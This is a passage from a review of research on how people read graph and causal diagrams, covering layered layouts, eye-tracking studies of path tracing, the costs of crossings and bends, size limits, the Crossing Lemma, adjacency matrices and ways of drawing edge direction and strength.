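Sugiyama therefore used a shortcut. The program sorts the nodes in a level by the average position of their neighbours in the level above. A node whose neighbours are first and second has an average of 1.5, so it goes to the left of a node whose neighbours are second and fourth, with an average of 3. The program works down the levels and then back up, and repeats this until the orders recur or it reaches a set number of rounds. The result usually has few crossings, though not always the fewest possible.

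In the one direct comparison here, people found paths less reliably in layered drawings than in grid or force-directed ones. Pohl, Schmitt and Diehl (2009), in *Comparing the Readability of Graph Layouts using Eyetracking and Task-oriented Analysis*, tested 36 students on all three layouts, using random graphs of 10 to 20 nodes. A force-directed layout program treats nodes as particles that repel each other and edges as springs that pull them together. Students found a path between two nodes 58% of the time with the layered drawings, 91% with the grid and 93% with the force-directed layout. Eye tracking showed that they often looked at crossings in the layered drawings, which suggests that they had trouble following the edges.

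This was a hard test for layered drawing, because a random graph has no hierarchy for the levels to show. Pohl and colleagues expected layered drawing to do better for finding a node's parents or following a flow through a graph with a clear hierarchy, but they did not test this. Those tasks are much closer to what readers do with a causal diagram. In the countryside diagram, layered drawing puts most causes above their effects, and the feedback from foxes to rabbits stands out because it is the only arrow that goes up.

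In the eye-tracking study, students using the grid drawings nearly always found a path, but it was the shortest one in only 2% of cases, apparently because they ignored long edges. Layered drawings also have long edges, wherever an influence skips a level, so readers may miss those too. A reader who overlooks the long edge from rabbits to foxes would see only the route through eagles and conclude that more rabbits mean fewer foxes.

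### From unlabelled dots to causal diagrams

Most of these experiments used small, undirected graphs that didn't represent anything, so their results may not all apply to causal diagrams. Crossings should also make causal diagrams harder to read, since readers still have to follow edges. Purchase's graph was sparse enough to draw without crossings, but they become more numerous and harder to avoid as graphs grow.

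Layout rules other than minimizing crossings may rank differently when the nodes mean something. Purchase, Allder and Carrington (2002), in *Graph Layout Aesthetics in UML Diagrams*, showed students pairs of labelled software diagrams with 12 or 14 nodes and asked which they preferred. Seventy students judged one type of diagram and 90 judged another. For both types, more than 90% preferred fewer crossings. In the final ranking, grid alignment came second and direction of flow third, ahead of bends. Grid alignment had made no difference in the 1997 experiment, which had not tested flow. The researchers hadn't planned to study flow in 2002 either, but added it because so many students said they liked arrows to run from top to bottom or from left to right.

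This gives some support for layered drawing, but not strong support, because the final ranking relied heavily on interviews with six people and the Lombardi experiment showed that preferences can be a poor guide to performance. Purchase and colleagues regard performance as the real test. Still, they seem right to warn more broadly that an algorithm that works well on abstract graphs will not necessarily produce a useful drawing of a real system.

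The standard calculation of stress ignores the direction of edges. Eagles and trapping both affect foxes, so they are two steps apart, and a low-stress drawing puts them fairly close together even though neither affects the other. Rain and rabbits are also two steps apart and are drawn at the same distance, but rain does affect rabbits, so a reader can't tell from distance which pair is causally connected. A layered drawing at least puts rain above rabbits, but it has a similar weakness, because it may put trapping next to eagles only because there was room.

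Keeping related nodes together can also justify breaking a layout rule. Some of the few students who preferred the software diagram with more crossings said that it kept related classes together. In a causal diagram, someone might reasonably accept an extra crossing to keep all the predators together, since an obvious group is easier to remember as a chunk. None of the algorithms described here would add a crossing for this reason unless the groups were specified in the input.

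## How do people trace a path through several links?

Tracing a path takes both eyesight and memory. A reader looking for the shortest route between two nodes has to choose an edge at each step, count the edges and remember which routes have failed. After finding a complete route, the reader still has to compare it with others, because a shorter one may exist.

### Watching people search

Dawson (2013), in *A Search Set Model of Path Tracing in Graphs*, gives an unusually detailed account of these steps. Twelve students looked for the shortest path between a red node and a blue node in 144 graphs, each with 75 nodes and 150 edges. They knew that the path had two, three or four edges, and they had 90 seconds to find it. They pointed a pen at each node they considered, and a tablet recorded its movements. Dawson analyzed the recordings for 24 of the graphs.

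The students were supposed to search from the red node to the blue node, but they often worked backwards from blue, especially when the task was hard. About 87% of the routes they tried began at one of these two nodes. They seldom restarted from a promising node in the middle, perhaps because an uncoloured node is harder to find again.

At each node, participants tended to take the edge that pointed most directly at the target. About two thirds of their routes followed this pattern at every edge, or at every edge except the first or last. If even the most direct edge pointed 90 degrees or more away from the target, they were more likely to choose a different one. They often abandoned a route one edge short of the limit, or as soon as it went past the target. These habits save time, but they fail when the correct path goes past the target and comes back.

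The diagram doesn't show which edges a reader has ruled out, and the students were poor at remembering which routes they had rejected. They often retraced a route immediately or after trying others, even if they had already followed it several times. One admitted to looking at a path "more times than was helpful".

Some of the routes students traced didn't exist, because they often mistook an edge passing behind a node for a link to that node. Dawson had drawn a white halo around every node to prevent this and taught the students what it meant, but some said it still took extra effort to notice.

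On average, the students found the right path only 58.7% of the time, with individual scores ranging from 35% to 79%. There were only twelve of them, and pointing with a pen may have interfered with the search. Still, no path had more than four edges, and the students could see the whole graph throughout.

### The pull towards the target

Huang noticed that readers prefer edges that head towards the target, and called this the geodesic-path tendency (the geodesic is the straight line between the start and target nodes). In the first of two eye-tracking studies in *Establishing Aesthetics based on Human Graph Reading Behavior* (Huang, 2013), people searched for short paths in graphs of no more than 11 nodes. Huang drew each graph twice, once with crossings on the shortest path and once without. The twelve people whose results Huang analysed took an average of 9.4 seconds with crossings and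 7.8 seconds without.

The eye-movement videos suggested that dead ends, rather than the crossings themselves, slowed people down. People's eyes passed smoothly through the crossings, but they lost time on edges that headed towards the target without reaching it. The drawings with crossings happened to have more of these edges. In one pair of drawings, people were slightly faster with eight crossings on the path than with none, though the difference was not significant. Most people started at the top or left, where the drawing with crossings had only one edge to follow and the other had four.

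The second study, mentioned earlier, tested 16 people on six drawings. In one drawing, the shortest path had three edges and no crossings, but it swung well away from the straight line between its ends. Fifteen of the 16 first tried a four-edge route that stayed closer to the line, and three gave the wrong answer. One of them said, "I often found the shortest route last."

Huang identified the tendency mostly by watching videos, which *Reading Strategies for Graph Visualizations that Wrap Around in Torus Topology* (2023) describes as a limitation. But Huang, Eades and Hong confirmed it in controlled experiments in *A graph reading behavior* (2009). They also found that people read a path better when its side branches led away from the target. A designer can use this to make one important path easy to find, but doing so for every pair of nodes is much harder because an edge that leads away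 from one target may lead directly toward another.

Readers also like to keep going straight, which can conflict with heading for the target. In one of Dawson's graphs, three students followed an edge to the correct middle node, then continued in roughly the same direction and missed the edge that turned off to the target.

### What bends and crossings cost

Ware, Purchase and colleagues (2002), in *Cognitive measurements of graph aesthetics*, estimated how many seconds each obstacle adds. They showed 43 students graphs of 42 nodes with two nodes highlighted, and asked for the shortest path between them, which had three, four or five edges. The students were right 93% of the time. The researchers then looked for the combination of path properties that best predicted how long people took:

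time in seconds = −4.970 + 1.390 × (path length) + 0.01699 × (total bend in degrees) + 0.654 × (crossings on the path) + 0.295 × (side branches)

Total bend is the sum of the changes in direction at the nodes along the path, so a straight path has a total bend of zero. Purchase's 1997 experiment instead tested bends within single edges. Side branches are the edges that leave the path at its nodes. According to Dawson, the four properties together accounted for 78% of the variation in response time.

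The table works out the predicted time for two imaginary paths.

| Part of the equation | First path | Seconds | Second path | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 edges | 5.56 | 5 edges | 6.95 |
| Total bend | 100° | 1.70 | 200° | 3.40 |
| Crossings | 3 | 1.96 | 6 | 3.92 |
| Side branches | 5 | 1.48 | 8 | 2.36 |
| Constant | | −4.97 | | −4.97 |
| Total | | 5.7 | | 11.7 |

The second path has only one more edge but takes about twice as long to trace. The extra edge accounts for 1.4 of the 6 additional seconds, and the rest comes from how the path is drawn and how many edges branch off it.

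One crossing slows a reader about as much as 38 degrees of bend. Suppose a layout program can remove a crossing from a path by moving a node, but the path then turns 60 degrees more. Removing the crossing saves the reader 0.65 seconds, but the extra bend adds 1.02 seconds, so the drawing with the crossing is slightly better. A program that only counts crossings would produce the slower drawing.

The study also qualifies the 1997 result on crossings. That experiment compared drawings by their total number of crossings, but Ware and colleagues, including Purchase, found that only the crossings on the shortest path mattered. Once they accounted for those, the total for the whole drawing did not improve the prediction. A drawing can therefore have many crossings in one corner and still be easy to use for a path that doesn't go there.

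Korner and Albert, however, found that crossings anywhere in a drawing slowed people down, even when none of them touched the relevant edges. Huang suggests that their result differs because the two nodes weren't highlighted. Readers had to find the nodes and then remember where they were, or keep checking, which exposed them to more of the drawing. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yoghourdjian and colleagues highlighted the nodes and still found that features of the whole graph mattered more than those of the path.

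### Why the equation fails for long paths

The constant, −4.970, is the value that makes a straight line best fit the data for paths of three to five edges. It is not the time for any step of the task, and it has no meaning for a path of length zero. The equation gives an impossible time of −0.8 seconds for a straight path of three edges with no crossings or side branches.

We would expect a negative constant if each additional edge takes longer to trace than the last. Suppose, for illustration, that time grew with the square of path length, so that paths of three, four and five edges took 2.7, 4.8 and 7.5 seconds. The best-fitting straight line has a slope of 2.4 and a constant of −4.6. It fits well within that range, but at ten edges it predicts 19.4 seconds instead of 30. We can't tell from Ware and colleagues' data what happens at ten edges, where readers might also lose count or give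 up.

The equation underestimates how long people took on Dawson's larger graphs, even though the paths were short. The average path in the 120 graphs Dawson analyzed statistically had three edges, 159 degrees of bend, 14 crossings and 17 side branches. The equation gives about 16 seconds for such a path, but the students took 39. Using a pen probably slowed them down, and the 39 seconds includes wrong answers. They also spent a lot of time on routes that led nowhere, which the equation accounts for only through the number of side branches.

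Dawson, Munzner and McGrenere (2015), in *A search-set model of path tracing in graphs*, propose also counting the obstacles on all the routes that people are likely to try before they find the right one. They call these routes the "search set" and predict them from habits such as heading for the target. In Dawson's analysis, adding the crossings in the search set raised the share of variation explained from 77% to 79% for response time and from 58% to 62% for errors, a modest gain for a fairly elaborate model. In the final analysis of errors, crossings in the search set made a significant difference, but crossings on the correct path no longer did. People may therefore get the answer wrong because of crossings on a wrong route.

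### Shallow crossings

Ware and colleagues' equation adds the same 0.654 seconds for every crossing, but some crossings slow people down much more than others. For the second eye-tracking study, Huang drew a graph of 32 nodes and 43 edges in three ways. The path that people had to find looked identical each time, and only the edges around it moved. People typically took about 7 seconds to find the path when nothing crossed it, 15 when edges crossed it at nearly right angles, and 29 when they crossed it at shallow angles. Nobody made a mistake, since there was only one possible route.

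When lines crossed at nearly right angles, people's eyes moved more slowly but still smoothly. At shallow angles, their eyes went back and forth around the crossings, as if people were unsure which line to follow. One participant explained that with a small angle "you have to be careful" to reach the right node.

Ware and colleagues had suggested a reason for this. Some cells in the visual system respond most strongly to lines at a particular angle, but they also respond to lines at similar angles. Two lines that run in almost the same direction therefore excite many of the same cells, so the brain has more trouble telling them apart than two lines that cross at a right angle and excite different cells.

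Huang's comparison used only one drawing of each kind, but *Larger crossing angles make graphs easier to read* reports two further experiments that support it. In the first, 22 people gave the length of a path crossed by a set of parallel edges, and they did better when the crossing angle was larger. In the second, 37 people looked for shortest paths in drawings of real networks. Of four ways to measure crossing angle, the smallest angle on the path best predicted performance. One very shallow crossing may therefore slow a reader on an otherwise clear path. When a program can't remove a crossing, it can often help by widening the angle.

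### What the eyes do well

People do more with a graph than follow lines. *Bridging Network Science and Vision Science* (Bae, Cave and colleagues, 2025) lists five perceptual mechanisms and discusses which tasks depend on them. Most tasks depend on several mechanisms, so the table gives only typical examples.

| Mechanism | What it does | Example in a graph |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Selects part of the scene and filters out the rest | Following one edge past others |
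| Visual search | Moves attention around until the target turns up | Finding a node by its label |
| Perceptual organisation | Groups things that are close together, similar or in line | Seeing a cluster of nodes |
| Ensemble coding | Estimates the average or spread of many items at a glance | Judging which region is densest |
| Object recognition | Matches a shape with one in long-term memory | Spotting a familiar pattern, such as a triangle |

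Path tracing relies heavily on attention, which has to move along the line without slipping onto another. In experiments with simple curves, people traced at about 40 degrees of visual angle per second. The laptop screen in Huang's studies was roughly 30 degrees wide from where people sat, so at that speed they could have followed a line across it in under a second. Bae and colleagues warn that crossings make tracing harder in a graph. But people took about 7 seconds to find Huang's path even when nothing crossed it, which suggests that they spent most of that time on other tasks, such as choosing edges and checking the answer.

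The other mechanisms help with some of those steps. A reader can see at a glance how many edges leave a node if there are fewer than four, but has to count or estimate four or more. Grouping makes a straight path easy to follow, and Dawson suspects that it also made students miss the turning in the middle of one, because they saw the straight line as a single link.

Different mechanisms also favour different layouts. Bae and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people looked for cliques, sets of nodes that are all linked to one another. People took 27 seconds in a drawing with 7 crossings and 8 seconds in a force-directed drawing with 13. Bae and colleagues think the dense crossings helped by making the clique a recognisable shape. This explanation is plausible but was made after the fact, and they recommend testing such explanations with new experiments. For now, it is a reason not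 to judge a layout for every task by how well people trace paths in it.

### From paths to causes

Bae and colleagues limit their framework to graphs of 21 to 50 nodes with undirected, unweighted edges, whereas the edges in a causal diagram have directions, weights and signs.

Clear arrowheads can make the search easier because readers can ignore every edge that points into the node they have reached. A node with six edges may have only two left to follow. Readers who work backwards from the target, as Dawson's students often did, have to follow only the incoming edges instead.

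Signs make mistakes more serious. A reader who overlooks one negative arrow gets the effect backwards, whereas miscounting a path's edges by one still gives nearly the right length. Visual errors also matter more, because a reader who follows the wrong line at a shallow crossing, or mistakes an edge passing behind a node for a link to it, forms a false belief about what causes what.

Because edges differ in strength, the shortest path is a poor guide to the most important one. If the influences are linear, a path of two edges weighted 0.2 and 0.3 has an effect of 0.06, while a path of four edges, each weighted 0.9, has an effect of 0.66, about eleven times as large. A reader who searches in the usual way and stops at the first short route would miss most of the influence.

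When several routes lead to the same effect, the reader has to combine them. If all the routes have the same sign, that sign gives the direction of the total effect, but if the signs conflict, the direction depends on the strengths. When the routes share a section, the reader can sometimes trace it just once, with only one number to carry along it. In the countryside example, both routes from rain to foxes go through grass and rabbits before they separate. The two routes from rabbits to foxes had a combined effect of 0.4 with the milder eagles. If the weights from rain to grass and from grass to rabbits are 0.8 and 0.5, the total effect of rain on foxes is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16.

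To judge total influence, though, a reader must find *every* route, and people's search habits are badly suited to that. Dawson's students knew that a path existed and how long it could be, so they could stop when they found a good one. Someone adding up influences can't tell when they have found all the routes, and must remember exactly which ones they have already counted. Routes that start by leading away from the target are the easiest to miss. If the eagles are off to one side of the page, a reader may follow the arrow straight from rabbits to foxes and never look for the route through the eagles.

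## At what size and density do node-link diagrams stop working?

People start to fail at finding the shortest path between two nodes when a graph has between 50 and 100 nodes, depending on its density. The best evidence is a 2020 experiment by Yoghourdjian and colleagues, who increased the size and density of their graphs until people could no longer do the task.

### Finding the breaking point

The 22 participants all had a background in computer science and had seen node-link diagrams before. The 42 graphs, drawn by a force-directed program, came in seven sizes, from 25 to 175 nodes, and three densities, with two graphs for each combination of size and density. The researchers chose these sizes and densities after pilot tests, in which people did best at 25 nodes, found 175 too hard, and could not read graphs with a density above 6. In each drawing, the researchers highlighted two nodes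 on opposite sides and asked how many nodes lay on the shortest path between them.

The table shows where "wrong" and "unsure" answers together passed 50%.

| Density | Largest size before that point | Size from which most answers failed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75 nodes, 150 edges | 100 nodes, 200 edges |
| 4 | 50 nodes, 200 edges | 75 nodes, 300 edges |
| 6 | 25 nodes, 150 edges | 50 nodes, 300 edges |

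The node limit halves as density triples, but the edge limit hardly changes. A single limit of roughly 200 edges would fit all three rows. The researchers did not propose this rule, and steps of 25 nodes are too coarse to test it.

Each combination of size and density had only two graphs and 44 answers, so one awkward drawing could have shifted a threshold by a step. But Dawson's results fit the pattern, with students finding the right path 59% of the time in graphs just below the threshold for density 2. The thresholds also use a lenient standard, since they mark where readers fail half the time. If readers need to get a diagram right nine times in ten, the limit is probably lower.

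At density 6, with 75 nodes or more, the drawings were close to useless for the task. Accuracy fell to about 17%, the score expected from picking one of the six possible answers at random. The sample sizes behind the reported correlations imply that people answered "unsure" 22% of the time at density 2 and 47% at density 6. If the 17% counts "unsure" as a failure, people who gave an answer were right more often than chance.

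### Working harder, then giving up

The fall in pupil size and brain signals on the hardest tasks, mentioned earlier, may mean that people had stopped trying. The researchers excluded "unsure" answers from this analysis, so the fall occurred even when people gave a definite answer. If this interpretation is right, some readers give up on a diagram without saying so, and a definite answer doesn't prove that they read all of it.

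Other possible explanations don't seem to account for the whole pattern. A dense drawing darkens the screen slightly, which widens pupils, but that might explain only some of the rise in pupil size and not the fall. The EEG data came only from the last five seconds before each answer, when some people may have finished searching, but peak pupil size over the whole task fell too.

They also compared each person's theta activity during tasks that person had rated easy and hard. Theta activity consists of brain waves of about four to eight cycles a second, which tend to increase with mental effort. In easy tasks it was strongest towards the back of the head, which suggested to the researchers that people were judging the routes by eye. In hard tasks it also increased at the front, which would fit a step-by-step search in which people remember the best path so far. All nine sites they tested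 showed a large difference, but they had chosen those sites because the same recordings showed differences there, which probably exaggerates the effect. They also advise caution because the signals were noisy.

### Is it the path or the whole graph?

Yoghourdjian and colleagues combined accuracy, response time and ratings into one measure of difficulty, and checked which features of a drawing predicted it. The number of edges and the number of nodes each accounted for 70% of the variation on its own. The total number of crossings between edges accounted for 69%, but crossings between edges on the shortest paths accounted for only 47%. The length and straightness of the path were poor predictors on their own.

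This is almost the opposite of what Ware and colleagues found in 2002, most likely because their task was easier. Their graphs were small and had few crossings, so people probably found the path quickly and spent most of their time looking at it. In a harder graph, people try many wrong routes, and the obstacles on those routes can be anywhere in the drawing. Dawson's finding that crossings on wrong routes predicted errors supports this explanation.

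Another reason is statistical. Ware and colleagues never varied the number of nodes, so node count could not explain any of the differences between their drawings. In the 2020 experiment, the number of edges ranged from 50 to 1,050, which would outweigh most differences between paths. Larger graphs also had more crossings, so we can't tell from the experiment whether crossings made the task harder or merely increased with size. The path still mattered a little, since the best two-feature prediction combined the number of crossings in the whole drawing with the length of the shortest path.

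This suggests that straightening an important path is worthwhile in a small graph, but removing edges unrelated to that path may help more in a large one.

### Crossings that no layout can avoid

A better layout program might raise these thresholds, but only up to a point. Mathematicians have proved that a dense graph must have a very large number of crossings however anyone draws it. Their result is the crossing number inequality, or Crossing Lemma. For a graph with *n* nodes and *m* edges, it says:

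crossings ≥ *m*³ ÷ (27.3 × *n*²)

This version holds if there are at least 7.39 edges per node and no more than one edge between any two nodes. Take a graph with 500 nodes and 20,000 edges:

20,000³ ÷ (27.3 × 500²) ≈ 1,172,000

Even in the best possible drawing, the average edge would have about 117 crossings. The monitor in the 2020 experiment had 1920 × 1080 pixels, or about 2.07 million, so there would be more than one crossing for every two pixels.

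Many references give the constant as 29 instead of 27.3, which puts the minimum at about 1.10 million, but the difference hardly matters to someone reading such a dense diagram. *Improving the Crossing Lemma by Characterizing Dense 2-Planar and 3-Planar Graphs* (Büngener and Kaufmann, 2024) lowered the constant to 27.48, and *A first view on the density of 5-planar graphs* (Büngener, Franz and colleagues, 2025) lowered it to 27.3. That was still the best known value in October 2026, according to *Improvement of the Crossing Lemma for the odd-crossing number* (Almási and Tóth, 2026).

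The reason for the inequality is easier to see in a weaker version with a constant of 64, which has a short proof in Tóth's *Generalizations of the Crossing Lemma* (2025). Start with the best possible drawing of the 500 nodes and 20,000 edges, and keep each node with a probability of one in ten:

1. On average, 50 nodes remain. An edge survives only if both its ends do, which happens one time in a hundred, so about 200 edges remain.
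2. A graph without crossings has fewer than three edges per node, which is 150 edges for 50 nodes. Each edge beyond that adds at least one crossing, so the sample has at least 50 crossings on average.
3. A crossing involves two edges and therefore four nodes. All four survive one time in 10,000.
4. The full drawing must therefore have at least 50 × 10,000 = 500,000 crossings.

Mathematicians reduced 64 to 27.3 by using the fact that as a graph gets denser, some edges must have several crossings each. Removing one such edge therefore removes several crossings. There is little room for further improvement, because Tóth describes graphs that can be drawn with only about 2.5 times the guaranteed minimum number of crossings. Many other graphs need far more.

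Because the formula cubes the number of edges, cutting 20,000 edges to 5,000 while keeping all the nodes lowers the guaranteed minimum number of crossings by a factor of 64, to about 18,300. The diagram would still be unreadable, but no layout program could reduce the crossings that much while keeping all the edges.

The inequality doesn't cover the sparser graphs in the 2020 experiment, but Büngener and Kaufmann list simpler formulas that do. At the thresholds, these formulas give a minimum of 418 crossings for 50 nodes and 300 edges, and 92 for 75 nodes and 300 edges. For 100 nodes and 200 edges, the lower bound is zero, so a better layout might help with sparse graphs. One of the smallest graphs in the experiment, with 25 nodes and 50 edges, had 57 crossings as drawn, and its lower bound is also zero. It may still need some crossings, because some graphs with few edges can't be drawn without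 them.

### Replacing the lines with a table

An adjacency matrix avoids crossings altogether because it has no lines. It is a table with a row and a column for every node, and a filled cell marks an edge. In this matrix of the countryside diagram, each row is a cause and each column an effect:

| | Rain | Grass | Rabbits | Eagles | Foxes | Trapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rain** | | + | | | | |
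| **Grass** | | | + | | | |
| **Rabbits** | | | | + | + | |
| **Eagles** | | | | | − | |
| **Foxes** | | | | | | |
| **Trapping** | | | | | − | |

To see what directly affects foxes, a reader can look down one column and find rabbits, eagles and trapping. Adding more edges would fill more cells without hiding any of these. Following a path is more awkward because nothing on the page connects one step to the next. To get from rain to foxes, the reader looks along the row for rain, finds the mark under grass, goes to the row for grass, finds the mark under rabbits, and so on.

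Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola compared node-link diagrams with matrices in the mid-2000s, using random graphs of 20, 50 and 100 nodes. Fekete's 2014 keynote, *Matrix-Based Visualization of Graphs*, lists the seven tasks as estimating the number of nodes, estimating the number of edges, and finding the most connected node, a node with a given name, an edge between two nodes, a common neighbour and a path. The densest graph had 100 nodes and 3,600 edges, six times the highest density in the 2020 experiment. Yoghourdjian and colleagues report that, on graphs like these, matrices were better for many tasks but not for finding paths, which stayed very difficult in a matrix at any density.

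Okoe, Jianu and Kobourov, in *Node-link or Adjacency Matrices*, summarise the same experiment differently, saying that matrices outperformed node-link diagrams on *every* task when the graphs were large and dense. Their own results are more favourable to node-link diagrams. They tested 864 people online with two real networks, one of 258 cooking ingredients joined by 1,090 edges and the other of 332 American airports joined by 2,126. Each person used only one type of display. People using node-link diagrams were more accurate in five of the ten comparisons on tasks about connections and less accurate in three. Matrices did better in two of the four comparisons on tasks about groups of nodes.

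Node-link diagrams did well in Okoe and colleagues' study at two or three times the size at which people failed in the 2020 experiment. This may be because participants could zoom, move nodes and highlight a node's edges, and because some of the tasks were much simpler, such as selecting all the neighbours of one node. A comparison also shows only which display is better, so even the better one can be bad.

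Matrices seem the safer choice for getting a general impression of a large graph. In *Comparative Evaluation of Bipartite, Node-Link, and Matrix-Based Network Representations*, Abdelaal, Schiele and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people three overview tasks on directed networks of 500 nodes and two tasks on smaller networks. Matrices were the most reliable across the tasks. Bipartite layouts, which show every node twice in two parallel rows or columns and draw edges between them, showed the overall structure well.

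Matrices also have a size limit. On a screen 1,080 pixels high, each row of a 500-node matrix would get about two pixels, too few for a readable label. Matrices could still be useful alongside a causal diagram for looking up direct influences. They are a poor replacement for it because readers need to follow paths to see how a distant cause produces its effect, and matrices are worst at that task.

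### How little is known about larger graphs

Most experiments have stayed well below these limits. In their 2018 survey of 152 experiments, Yoghourdjian and colleagues found a median size of 49.5 nodes and 73 edges. The median density was 1.5, lower than the easiest density in the 2020 experiment. Sixty-five of the reports did not state the number of edges, so readers can't calculate their graphs' exact density.

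These sizes are not a random sample of the graphs people might want to read, because experimenters often shrink a graph after a pilot test. In one case, pilot participants could not complete the tasks on the largest graph. The reviewers admit they shrank several graphs themselves, mainly to keep sessions short. Success rates in the published experiments may therefore be high because experimenters chose graphs that people could handle.

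Of the 24 surveyed experiments that used more than 500 nodes, 20 let people extract parts of the graph, and these often did not report how many nodes were on the screen. Questions also tended to be more general for larger graphs. The largest graph had 113 million nodes and 1.8 billion edges, but participants only had to judge how similar it looked to other graphs. People may be able to recognise the overall shape of a graph that is too large for them to follow its edges.

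Based on the survey, the reviewers tentatively suggested a limit of 200 nodes and 10% of possible edges for tasks that need detailed analysis. They thought this limit reflected experimenters' intuition and called for a controlled test. By their formula, a graph at both limits would have almost 4,000 edges, or 20 per node. Judging by the 2020 experiment, that limit looks far too high for finding paths. The experiment also suggests that people would be very unlikely to find shortest paths in a static hairball of 1,000 nodes, though hardly anyone has tested this directly.

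### How far the thresholds apply

The 2020 thresholds are for one demanding task, in which people had to find the shortest path between two highlighted nodes that were always on opposite sides of the drawing. With a larger diagram, people might still be able to check whether a cause affects a nearby node, but they would probably fail to add up every route between two distant nodes even with a smaller one.

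The researchers also generated all the graphs with a program based on one model, in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many edges, so a few become hubs. The resulting graphs resemble some biological networks, but many causal diagrams are structured differently, for example as a series of stages. The researchers also used only one layout method. A layered drawing might make a causal process easier to follow, though Pohl and colleagues found that layered drawings made paths harder to find in random graphs.

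The edges had no direction, and arrowheads might help by ruling out some routes. But the nodes had no labels. Readers of a real causal diagram usually have to find the nodes by name before they can start, and the names take up space needed for edges. Participants also had to search by eye alone, and when a few began tracing paths with the mouse pointer, the researchers asked them to stop.

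## How should direction, sign and strength be drawn on an edge?

An edge in a causal diagram has to show which way the influence runs, whether it promotes or suppresses the effect, and how strong it is. In a small diagram, an arrowhead, a plus or minus sign and a printed number do this well, but crowded diagrams have little room for them. Designers have therefore tried to show the same information through the line's shape, colour, thickness or movement. People read some of these cues quite inaccurately.

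### Why arrowheads fail at busy nodes

An arrowhead usually sits at the end of its edge, where the other edges that touch the node can crowd it. Suppose a node is a circle 20 pixels wide, and each arrowhead is 10 pixels long and 8 wide. Each arrowhead then takes up about 23 degrees as measured from the node's centre, so at most 15 can fit around the node, and only if the edges are evenly spaced. If the edges arrive from random directions, at least two arrowheads will overlap about a third of the time when there are three edges and 78% of the time when there are five. An arrowhead that touches an outgoing edge may also seem to belong to that edge.

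A program can slide arrowheads along their edges to clearer spots. Binucci and colleagues (2016) showed that placing them without overlaps is computationally hard, and offered heuristics for it. *Placing Arrows in Directed Graph Layouts* (2022) tests such methods more extensively. When arrowheads move, readers can no longer rely on finding them at the ends of edges.

### Tapered and moving edges

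In 2009, Holten and van Wijk compared ordinary arrows with five alternatives. One was a tapered edge, which is wide at the cause and narrows to a point at the effect. Another curved clockwise, and the other three changed from dark to light, light to dark or green to red. People had to say whether a directed connection joined two nodes in a random graph. In *An Extended Evaluation of the Readability of Tapered, Animated, and Textured Directed-Edge Representations* (2011), Holten, Isenberg and colleagues report that tapered edges clearly did best, and they blame the poor result for arrows mainly on overlapping arrowheads. Combining cues, such as tapering and curvature, brought no significant improvement.

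Two follow-up experiments compared tapered edges with new designs. In both, people had to say whether they could get from a green node to an orange node in exactly one step. *Performance Evaluation of Tapered, Curved, and Animated Directed-Edge Representations in Node-Link Graphs* (Holten, Isenberg and colleagues, 2010) describes the first experiment, which had 27 participants and graphs of 60 to 135 nodes. It compared tapered edges with animated edges, which were dashed lines whose dashes moved towards the effect, and with curved edges, which bent sharply near the cause and then straightened out.

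| Edge | Average time | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tapered | 1.8 seconds | 4.2% |
| Animated | 1.9 seconds | 4.2% |
| Curved | 2.7 seconds | 10.2% |

The 2011 experiment dropped the curves and added edges made of small chevrons (›››). It also tested versions of the animated and chevron edges with the pattern stretched on long edges and squeezed on short ones, so that a reader could judge an edge's length from a small piece of it. Twenty-five people each answered 300 questions on graphs of 70, 140 and 280 nodes. They answered fastest with tapered edges, averaging 1.32 seconds, compared with 1.57 seconds for the slowest design. The animated edges with the adjusted pattern had the highest accuracy, at 97.4%, significantly better than tapered edges, and the chevrons had the lowest, at 93.2%.

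These scores are less impressive than they look, because only a quarter of the questions had an edge running the right way. Someone who always answered "no" would have been right 75% of the time, as would someone who spotted every line but ignored its direction. Even so, people could usually check a single link within two seconds in a graph of 280 nodes, which is far larger than the graphs in which they fail to find shortest paths. They already knew which two nodes to look at and had only one possible edge to check.

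Neither follow-up included ordinary arrows, so they add nothing to the 2009 case against arrowheads. Other researchers have had different results. Bae, Ventocilla and colleagues (2017) found in *Evaluating Multi-attributes on Cause and Effect Relationship Visualization* that people judged direction correctly 95.5% of the time with either arrows or tapered edges. Their graph had only 18 nodes and 25 edges, so arrowheads would seldom have overlapped. Jenny and colleagues found that arrows did better than tapered lines on maps of flows between places. *Visualising Geographically-Embedded Origin-Destination Flows* (2019) mentions long paths as a possible reason. A long edge narrows so gradually that any short piece of it looks almost uniform in width.

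Arrows therefore seem fine for a sparse causal diagram, and most readers already understand them. Tapering is worth trying once arrowheads start to overlap. Animation works about as well as tapering but can't be used in print. One participant in the 2010 experiment worried that moving lines suggest something flowing over time, which would misrepresent many causal influences.

### How precisely people read strength

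Designers most often show strength by the width of the line, but they can also use darkness, colour, length or a printed number. Bae, Ventocilla and colleagues tested several of these online with 64 people. Participants had to read off each edge's strength and certainty, both from 1 to 5. They found exact answers so hard that the researchers also accepted answers one level too high or too low.

| What people read | How the edge showed it | Answers within one level |
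|---|---|---|
| Strength | Printed number | 86% |
| Strength | Width | 76% |
| Strength | Hue, from cyan to blue | 75% |
| Certainty | Printed number | 86% |
| Certainty | Darkness | 78% |
| Certainty | Blur | 76% |
| Certainty | Gaps in the line | 67% |

All five levels were equally common, so a person who answered "3" every time would have scored 60%. Compared with that baseline, people got only a rough idea of strength from width or hue. People read numbers more accurately and faster, taking 6.2 seconds compared with 7.5 for width and 7.9 for hue, though only the difference from hue was significant. Some people still made errors with numbers, apparently because they did not understand that they had to convert them from a 0-to-1 scale to the five-point scale.

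The best cue also depends on the task. Guo, Huang and Laidlaw (2015), in *Representing Uncertainty in Graph Edges*, gave 20 students undirected graphs of the same size. When the students had five seconds to find an edge of a given strength, they did best with width. When they had three seconds to judge which of two graphs had the stronger edges overall, width was the worst of the three cues, six percentage points behind hue. In a pilot test, people took two to three times as long to find an edge of medium strength as to find one at either extreme. Thick and thin lines stand out, but readers have to compare a line of medium width with others.

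Showing strength by length causes a different problem, because the positions of the nodes determine how long each edge is. Suppose an edge's length in centimetres is 1 divided by the absolute value of its weight, so that strong influences are short. With weights of 0.6 from rabbits to foxes and 0.5 from rabbits to eagles, both predators are at most 2 cm from rabbits, so they are less than 4 cm from each other. If eagles have a weak effect on foxes, with a weight of −0.1, that edge should be 10 cm long, so no drawing with straight edges can have all three lengths.

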